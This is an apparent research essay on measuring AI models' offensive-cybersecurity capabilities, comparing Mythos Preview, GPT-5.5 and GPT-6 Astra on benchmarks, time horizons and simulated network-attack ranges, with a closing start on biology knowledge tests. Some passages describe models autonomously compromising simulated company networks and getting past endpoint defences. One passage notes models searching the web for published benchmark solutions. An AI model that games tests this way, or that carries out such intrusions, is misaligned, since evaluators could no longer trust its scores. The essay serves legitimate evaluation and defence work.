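Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. It estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar security skills. Within weeks, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, citing tests by AISI. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

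These reports compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before Anthropic had finished work on the model. Epoch AI scored this checkpoint separately from the version that Glasswing participants received on 7 April. It found the checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5 and the 7 April version much stronger.

On AISI's simulated company network, the early checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Press accounts of GPT-5.5's result conflict. Axios reported 2 successes in 10 attempts, while Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview* reported 3 for GPT-5.5 and 2 for Mythos Preview. AISI's later post also reports 3 for GPT-5.5. With ten attempts per model, a difference of one success is far too small to rank the models.

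Saturation also hid the gap, because scores were already near the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which appeared in May, were hard enough to tell them apart. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code through 18 of the 41 flaws. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 did so through none. It took control of the program's execution on one flaw, and succeeded fully on that flaw when it used OpenAI's own command-line tool. None of the seven other publicly available models got that far on any flaw.

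The people who saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview read their evidence correctly, but that evidence was about a weaker model than the one Anthropic released.

### Ahead of the security trend, or ahead in general?

If Mythos Preview was far enough ahead in general capability, there is no separate jump in security to explain. If security scores rise by 14 points a year, like the general ECI, which is the aim of Epoch's scaling, a seven-month lead is worth about 8 points and a three-month lead 3.5 points. If the general trend passes through GPT-5, which had 150 points in August 2025, it had reached about 159 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight months later. By this rough calculation, general capability alone would explain a seven-month lead if the model had an ECI of about 167. For a three-month lead, the lower end of Epoch's interval, an ECI of about 163 would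 be enough.

GPT-5.5 Pro, which took the lead on the ECI later that month, has an interval of about 159 to 165. The central estimate for Mythos Preview, 167, is above that range, which suggests that the model was either unusually good at security or well ahead of every other model in general. The lower end of the estimate, 163, is within the range and would not require either explanation.

A general ECI for Mythos Preview would help to decide between these possibilities, but Epoch AI lists only a security score for the early checkpoint. Some indirect evidence suggests that the model was not far ahead in everything. AISI calculated how quickly the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling since late 2024, and adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. However, one model among many cannot move such an estimate far, so this does not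 rule out a considerable general lead.

The middle of GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is about 162, which is 2 points above the general trend for late April and puts the model almost two months ahead. Epoch puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead in security. The one-month difference is well within the uncertainty of both figures, so general capability is enough to account for GPT-5.5's position in security. The standard model's general lead may be somewhat smaller than Pro's, because Pro does more computation per answer.

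Anthropic introduced its own general index in its evaluations of Mythos Preview. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe it as a version of Epoch's method that combines internal and public benchmarks and covers about 300 models. Anthropic uses it to look for acceleration by dividing the slope of progress in a later period by the slope in an earlier one. A steeper slope at Mythos Preview would suggest that the model had improved broadly, which would explain part of its security lead. But the two indices use different benchmarks and units, so the difference between their scores is meaningless. The ratio of slopes also describes general progress, so it cannot show whether security improved more than other capabilities.

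### A by-product of general progress?

When GPT-5.5 matched the early Mythos Preview, AISI concluded that the Anthropic model was probably not an isolated breakthrough. Slashdot quotes AISI's explanation that the security skills were "a byproduct of more general improvements in long-horizon autonomy, reasoning, and coding". The reasoning is that both companies were improving their models in general, and they are unlikely to have made the same special discovery within weeks of each other.

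The stronger April checkpoint weakens this argument, because GPT-5.5 did not match the model that Anthropic released. Even if it had matched, the result would have been ambiguous, since both companies could have trained their models specifically for security at the same time.

CyberGym offers more direct evidence. GPT-5's score on the benchmark rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when Wang and colleagues turned on step-by-step thinking. This thinking is a general mechanism that also helps with mathematics and programming, and the gain required no additional training in security. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly with thinking, so the effect varies by model.

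Narrow programming skill does not seem to be enough for security tasks. Models specialised for software engineering scored at most 2.0% on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues say this is because a typical software repair changes a few lines in one place, whereas triggering a vulnerability requires tracing an input through the whole program. If security skill is a by-product, it comes more from reasoning over large amounts of code than from practice at fixing it.

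A general improvement can also produce a sudden jump on an exploitation benchmark. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the exploit in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of attempts. If better reasoning raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it completes the exploit in 60% of attempts. Lee and Brumley's results are consistent with this explanation. The publicly available models made some progress beyond a crash on one class of flaw and almost none on another, which required them to reason about how V8 optimises code. Mythos Preview's results hardly differed between the two classes, which Lee and Brumley attribute to its underlying reasoning ability.

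Such jumps make the seven-month figure harder to interpret. A capability index can account for them by giving the benchmark a steep slope, but estimating that slope requires models with scores spread across the range. On ExploitGym, five of the seven models scored 6% or less. If the estimated slope is too shallow, a modest gain in capability adds too many index points, and Mythos Preview appears further ahead than it is. This uncertainty probably explains part of the width of Epoch's interval, which runs from 3 to 13 months.

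The main evidence for a jump specific to security is the gap between two strong models on ExploitBench. If general capability determined security skill, two models at the frontier in the same month should not differ by 18 flaws to none. The ten-step example shows that a moderate difference in general capability could produce a large difference in completed exploits, but a gap this large still makes it plausible that Anthropic's training favoured exploit development. Irregular allows for both causes, crediting the rise in late 2025 to better reasoning, better-selected training data and improved scaffolding.

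General gains in AI capability explain most of the rise in security scores and all of GPT-5.5's lead. They may leave anywhere from zero to several months of Mythos Preview's lead unexplained.

### GPT-6 Astra

Epoch's June analysis covers models up to Mythos 5, which Epoch considered modestly better than Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since produced another large increase. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, a benchmark built on real systems, compared with 34 (15%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase is 1.24 in log-odds, about the same as GPT-5 gained on CyberGym from thinking.

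Astra provides some evidence for both explanations. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes significant advances in both cybersecurity and agentic coding, as one would expect if better coding led to better cybersecurity. But a single general factor would not produce the results in the tables that OpenAI published with the model. As noze summarises them, Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench but comes fourth on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge.

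Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it is strong in mathematics as well as security. Because programs can check answers in mathematics, programming and exploitation, all three may have moved ahead of the general average together. Gains in security would then be a by-product of progress on checkable tasks, rather than of progress on all tasks.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench probably overstates its skill, because the benchmark uses vulnerabilities whose fixes have been public for some time. noze reports that Astra scored 39% on another benchmark, which was rebuilt to exclude historical vulnerabilities. Those tasks may also be harder, so the gap between the two scores does not measure how much the model had memorised.

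## The length of security tasks models can complete, compared with software tasks

Time horizons express a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. This gives security and other domains a common unit, which capability indices do not provide. The best-known series covers software engineering, which is only part of general capability, but horizons in mathematics and science have grown at similar rates.

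Until early 2026, horizons for security tasks doubled about as fast as horizons for software tasks, or slightly more slowly. The strongest models released since then complete almost all of the longest test tasks, so their horizons are too uncertain for a comparison of rates.

### How testers estimate a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, introduced the method in March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first step is to find out how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much as Epoch AI does for benchmarks, but with the logarithm of the human time t in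 place of an estimated difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which p equals 50%. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall when task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that β averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

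At 80% success, the log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than h, or about a fifth as long. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about one hour. Comparing a 50% horizon in security with an 80% horizon in software would create a large false gap. Doubling times depend less on the threshold. If β is the same for all models, both horizons grow by the same factor, and METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

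A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

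To find the trend, testers keep only the models whose horizons set a record at release, plot the logarithm of those horizons against release date, and fit a straight line. If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

Even large errors in the human times don't change the measured doubling time if they are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. Suppose the true horizon rises from 10 minutes to 160 minutes in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If testers overestimate every human time by a factor of two, they measure a rise from 20 minutes to 320 and still get four doublings. If they overestimate only the long tasks by that factor, they measure a rise from 10 minutes to 320, which is five doublings,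 and the doubling time appears to be 3.2 months.

### AISI's estimates for security

AISI's tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The 50% horizon on these tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. AISI's Trends Report calls this figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

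In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of models released since late 2024 was doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If success rates fall as steeply with task length in AISI's data as in METR's, its 50% horizon was about 80 minutes.

The two estimates differ at least partly because they start at different dates, so they do not show that progress sped up over the winter. The series in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, before reasoning models existed, while the 4.7-month estimate covers only the period since they appeared. The software trend also steepens with a later starting date, from a doubling every seven months since 2019 to roughly every four since 2024. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* describes a letter of 15 April 2026 in which British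 ministers warned companies about AI attacks, and reports a doubling every four months, compared with every eight months earlier. Readers could easily take this to mean that progress had become twice as fast within half a year.

Most of the human completion times in AISI's suite are expert estimates, though the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. These six largely determine the time horizons of the best models, but AISI has few human timings for them.

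The trend is also based on a small number of models. When AISI refitted it leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. But every fit uses the same six long tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, the trend is too steep in every fit.

### Peters and Lyptus Research

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applies METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from single terminal commands to the hardest Cybench puzzle. Across the seven models in the trend, which date from 2019 to mid-2025, the task-length horizon doubled about every five months.

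Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project himself, acknowledges its weaknesses. Each model tried each task only once, and on the competition puzzles it could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times. Peters roughly estimated most of the human times with the help of an AI model. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which Peters thinks was probably chance. Models searched the web for published solutions several times before Peters restricted their network access.

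Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of this work, then ran a larger study. Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, planned to include several attempts per task and time estimates from professionals. They also planned to add tasks from CVE-Bench and CyberGym, so that the long tasks would no longer all be competition puzzles. Ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks. According to Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the study cost about $70,000, of which about $10,000 went to the professionals.

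Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models since 2019 and every 5.7 months across those since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex, at 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 3.2 hours, were above both trend lines. GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That is one doubling time on the trend since 2024, so GLM-5's horizon was about half of what the trend for closed models gave at its release.

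The 9.8-month doubling time depends heavily on very old models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. An increase from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours is 8.6 doublings in a little over six years, or one roughly every nine months. If GPT-2's horizon had been 3 seconds, there would have been almost 12 doublings, or one about every six months. For the shortest tasks, Peters's earlier study relied on single commands that take people a few seconds, and an AI model judged the answers. A small absolute error in these times can change the long-run rate considerably, but it does not affect the trend since 2024.

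### How token budgets change the trend

GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that it was 10.5 hours with ten million. That is 3.4 times as long, or almost 1.8 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, increasing the budget fivefold lengthened the horizon by the same amount as ten months of progress.

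A larger budget changes the doubling time only if some models gain more from it than others. If every model's horizon became 3.4 times as long, the trend line would move up but keep the same slope. Suppose instead that an older model has a horizon of one hour on either budget because it gets stuck early, while a model released a year later reaches 4.3 hours on the small budget, matching the Lyptus trend, and 14.6 hours on the large one. The doubling time would then be 5.7 months on the small budget and 3.1 months on the large one.

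Real models seem to resemble this example. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, and the researchers at Lyptus think they are still underestimating the rate of progress. AISI still caps tokens and gives every model the same simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate time horizons.

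A real attacker has no fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, so time horizons measured under this cap are better for comparing models than for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do.

### Growth rates in security and software

AISI's software trend, which had a doubling time of 4.2 months before Mythos Preview, uses METR's results for the 80% horizon and starts with o1-preview in September 2024. It is the closest available match to AISI's own security series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) provides the longer software trend by combining new measurements with METR's original ones for pre-2023 models.

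| Domain and source | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, AISI (November 2025) | since early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Security, AISI (February 2026) | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Security, Lyptus | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Security, Lyptus | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Software, METR | since 2019 | 50% | 196 days | 3.6× |
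| Software, METR's data (AISI's fit) | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.3× |

The security horizon doubles only slightly more slowly than the software horizon, every 4.7 months compared with 4.2. At these rates, over the 17 months from o1-preview to February 2026, the security horizon would have grown by a factor of 12.3 and the software horizon by 16.5, so security would have fallen behind by less than two months of software progress. When AISI left out individual models, its estimates of the security doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which includes the software figure.

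The token cap could explain the rest of the difference. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, whereas METR gave them enough computation on its software tasks for performance to level off. The two rates would be equal if removing the cap lengthened security horizons by 24% more for each year later a model was released. GPT-5.3 Codex's 240% gain from a fivefold token budget makes an effect of this size plausible, but no one has published the same test for a series of models.

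The Lyptus figure is harder to reconcile with the software trend. Doubling every 5.7 months means that task length grows by a factor of 4.3 a year, compared with about 8 for the roughly four-month doubling that METR reported for software since 2024. To close this gap, the factor by which a larger budget increases task length would have to be 86% higher for each year newer a model is. That is possible, but only if older models gain much less from a larger budget than GPT-5.3 Codex did. A real lag in security is therefore more plausible on the Lyptus data than on AISI's.

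METR's suite mixes software tasks with machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so the comparison is partly between security tasks and other security tasks, which brings the two rates closer together. Like AISI's suite, it has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. An error of half a month in the software doubling time would be unsurprising and would be enough to remove the difference between AISI's two rates.

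Results from other domains also suggest that the rate in security is ordinary. METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, none of them dedicated to security, and found that horizons doubled every two to six months in programming, competition mathematics and science questions. The security doubling times from AISI (4.7 months) and Lyptus (5.7 months) fall within that range. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR named CVE-Bench and ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, as candidates for future work.

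The method also fails on benchmarks where longer tasks aren't harder. In tests of video understanding, models answer questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so a horizon in minutes of video is a poor measure of their ability. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. In security, length predicts difficulty reasonably well, according to Peters's fits, although AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes some that people find hard.

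### Shorter horizons at the same speed

Models can improve at the same rate in two domains while completing much longer tasks in one than in the other. In METR's study, the tasks models could complete by operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than the software and reasoning tasks they could complete, but both lengths doubled at about the same rate. Computer use therefore stayed around two years behind.

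Security also seemed far behind software at first. In mid-2025, Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, about a tenth of what METR had reported for software. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or almost a year and a half if the horizon doubles every five months. Peters suggested that security tasks might suit models less well because these tasks require long exploration with little feedback, and a single wrong step can ruin an exploit.

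But much of the gap probably came from how the human times were measured. A commenter pointed out that Cybench records the time of the fastest team in a competition, while METR averages over the professionals who succeed. If the fastest team needs 30 minutes for a puzzle that takes a typical expert two hours, a model that solves it half the time gets credit for a 30-minute task. Peters agreed that this could be a significant cause, since Cybench's times were also used as a reference to estimate times for the other competition puzzles.

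The Lyptus results support this explanation. Extrapolating back from 3.2 hours in February 2026, with a doubling time of 5.7 months, gives a horizon of a little over an hour in June 2025, about twelve times Peters's figure for the same month. AISI's figure for mid-2025 was also over an hour. Professional time estimates and different test conditions thus raised the estimated horizon roughly tenfold, while the doubling time went only from about 5 to 5.7 months.

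A time horizon of one hour for security tasks would have been near the lower end of the 50 to 200 minutes that METR found for software and reasoning tasks in 2025. AISI's software tests also show no tenfold gap between security and software. By mid-2025, models completed over 40% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. Security horizons were probably somewhat shorter than software horizons, but the evidence for a large gap is weak.

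### After spring 2026

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trend lines. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and it also solved the sixth when the cap was removed.

A success curve can only show the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time if the model starts to fail at some length. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so a model that succeeds at almost everything up to that length could have a horizon of 15 hours or several days. Both models therefore have very wide uncertainty ranges on AISI's chart, as described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

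As a rough estimate, if Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 was on the 4.7-month trend, the trend would reach eight hours in about August 2027. Mythos Preview's perfect results on tasks of that length would then put it about 17 months ahead, compared with seven months on Epoch's Cyber-ECI. This assumes that Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend and that six tasks are representative of all long security work, which they may not be.

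The software measurements became unreliable at almost the same time. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR's interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the software rate of one doubling every 4.2 months. METR advises against using such values for precise comparisons or extrapolation, and its tracker lists GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon.

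Later trend lines do not solve this problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), for example, projects METR's software horizons into future years but follows METR's own fitting rule and leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. Its trend since spring 2026 is therefore only an extension of the earlier one.

The data up to February 2026 are consistent with models' security capabilities keeping pace with their software capabilities or lagging slightly behind. They don't support a lasting lead for security. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may have changed this, but demonstrating a faster trend in security would require security tasks long enough for the models to fail and software measurements that still work.

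## Simulated attacks on whole networks

By spring 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's longest isolated tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours. An attack on a company can take days or weeks, and it is also a different kind of problem because the attacker must pursue one objective, such as a protected database, through dozens of steps on many machines. Most steps need something that an earlier one produced. A model that can do each step in isolation may still fail because it loses track of what it has found or keeps following a dead end until its budget runs out. Cyber ranges test for this by having a model carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish.

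AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and the builders have planted vulnerabilities that form a route to the objective.

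### From half the steps to the whole attack

No model had completed either range until April 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 summary by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to the summary, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated company network to completing more than half of the attack in eighteen months. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier.

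The table shows what followed on The Last Ones. Each model had ten attempts.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from AISI's later post. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so luck alone could explain the difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on this cyber range. However, the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The early checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI did not take its failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking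 industrial systems.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI tested it in July 2026 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Four closed models had solved The Last Ones by then (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack once and got slightly further on average than Opus 4.6. But it failed to run arbitrary code through any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the most capable models did so through an average of 20. The Last Ones evidently does not require the hardest kind of exploit development, and a model can get far in it by finding planted weaknesses and combining them.

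### How far more tokens take a model

AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, 40 times the limit it uses to measure time horizons. It plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. According to The Decoder's description of the chart, GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the newest models' curves still climb steeply past one million tokens. Mythos Preview's average was still rising at 100 million. A limit of one million tokens would therefore have hidden much of the gap between old and new models, and token caps have the same effect on measurements of time horizons.

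Extra tokens help partly because they let a model retry failed steps, so it can complete more attacks without being more skilled. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing any given step on each try, and a failed try only uses up tokens. With three tries per step, it gets past a step 87.5% of the time and completes a 32-step attack in 1.4% of runs. With five tries, the figures are 96.9% and 36%, and with seven they are 99.2% and 78%.

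Retries do not help with a step that the model cannot do at all. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a stall could mean the model lacks the security skill for the next step or cannot sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 performed as well as Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, which makes a planning problem plausible. Long-range planning is a general ability, so any gains on ranges that come from better planning result from general progress.

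A run of 100 million tokens is also affordable. It cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why completion rates jump

Success rates multiply over the steps of a network attack, as they did for the ten-step exploit described earlier, so the completion rate can jump even when ability rises steadily. If an attack has 32 independent steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p³². The average number of steps it completes before its first failure is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). In the table below, the odds of success at each step grow by a factor of about 3.6 from each row to the next. This is a constant gain in log-odds, and so in capability on the kind of scale that the ECI uses.

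| Success per step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 2.5 | 0.002% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99.1% | 27.9 | 76% |

Complete attacks alone show no progress in the first row, almost none in the second and a breakthrough in the third. The average number of steps gives much earlier warning, since it had already reached 16 for Opus 4.6, two months before any model completed the range.

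Published results show fewer complete attacks than this model predicts. An average of 16 steps corresponds to 95.3% success per step, which should produce complete attacks in 22% of runs. For averages of 17 and 22 steps, the predictions are 25% and 46%. Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and the early Mythos Preview should therefore have completed about nine of their thirty runs in total, but they completed four. Chance could explain part of the shortfall, but a shortfall would also be expected if some steps are much harder than others, so that many runs end at the same point. The NCSC's summary is consistent with this explanation. It reports that performance fell sharply in reverse engineering and in phases where the model had to manage several processes at once.

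When an attack includes one very hard step, a jump in the completion rate may reflect a single new skill. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps and 20% of the time at the hard one completes 15% of its attacks. If its success rate on the hard step rises to 80%, it completes 59%, even with no improvement on the other steps.

Steps also vary in size, because the builders decide where one ends and the next begins. Under the equal-steps assumption, the newer Mythos Preview's six completions in ten on The Last Ones imply 98.4% success per step, while its three in ten on Cooling Tower imply 84%, so Cooling Tower's seven steps must be much harder individually. A range with more steps is not necessarily harder, and step counts from different ranges cannot be compared on one scale.

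The steps are also not independent, because a model that misunderstands the network early on will probably make further mistakes, whereas one that understands it will do well throughout. This raises the completion rate for a given average success rate per step, which counteracts the effect of a single hard step.

### A hardened network

In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, nobody monitors the network, no software blocks the intruder, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. This is why the retries in the example above carried no risk of detection. On a monitored network, each failed attempt would give someone another chance to notice the attack. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's first completions only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint protection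 (software that detects and blocks attacks on individual machines) and real-time incident response.

Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, carries out part of that plan. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated endpoint protection. The model has to gain administrative control of the research section, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route to it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

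GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. Help Net Security reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A steady rise in reliability does not easily explain this result. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 76%. On Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success were about 3.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the odds on every step of Zero Energy had risen by that factor, a 76% completion rate for GPT-6 Astra would imply a rate of roughly 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost regardless of the number of steps. At that rate, GPT-5.6 Sol should have succeeded at least once unless it had only a handful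 of attempts. More likely, the attack includes something that the older model could not do at all. This fits AISI's account of the runs, in which both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on any earlier range.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the rate of progress since April "striking". CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 also exceeded the institute's forecasts, which it repeatedly raised during the year. Both statements compare progress in cybersecurity with AISI's expectations for cybersecurity, not with general capability. If one model never solves a range and the next always does, the results don't show a rate of improvement that can be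 compared with a general capability index.

### What a defender would change

Zero Energy was easier than its builders intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than planned, though no login credentials. In effect, they started inside the network, as on The Last Ones, and did not have to break in. The next version will test both starting positions. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks today, used no cloud services.

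The results may also understate what models could do to real networks. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve them. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy largely addresses the objection that models can only follow a route someone has planted for them, but not the objection that nobody was defending the network, because neither a person nor an AI system responded to alerts.

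Progress looks smaller on tests that include detection. In Irregular's assessment, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model solved more than twice as many of the benchmark's challenges overall. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the same model's perfect record on Zero Energy, unless the head start and missing protections in that test explain the difference.

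*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes defences on individual machines. The models its developers tested in June sometimes altered their attacks enough to get past these defences, but they left warning signals and struggled with long chains of steps after the initial break-in, and their results varied widely between runs. These models predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may handle long chains better. There is less reason to think they have stopped leaving warning signals, because Irregular's evasion scores are flat.

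Haigh expects attacks by the newest models to be detectable. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a company that doesn't check its alerts until the next morning could respond too late.

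## Biology knowledge tests and their saturation

The longest record of AI progress in biology comes from written questions. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for biological misuse, distinguishes these knowledge tests from applied tests, in which a model helps with research tasks, and from studies of whether people do better with a model's help. Most knowledge tests are recall tests, meaning someone with enough time and the published literature could answer them. They are cheap to run on every new model, which helps in comparing rates of progress, but top models had stopped improving on several of them by April 2025.

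### What the tests contain

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, including high-school biology, college biology and virology. The questions came from free online sources such as practice exams. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score 89.8% overall, based partly on top candidates' results in real exams and partly on educated guesses. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% overall, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

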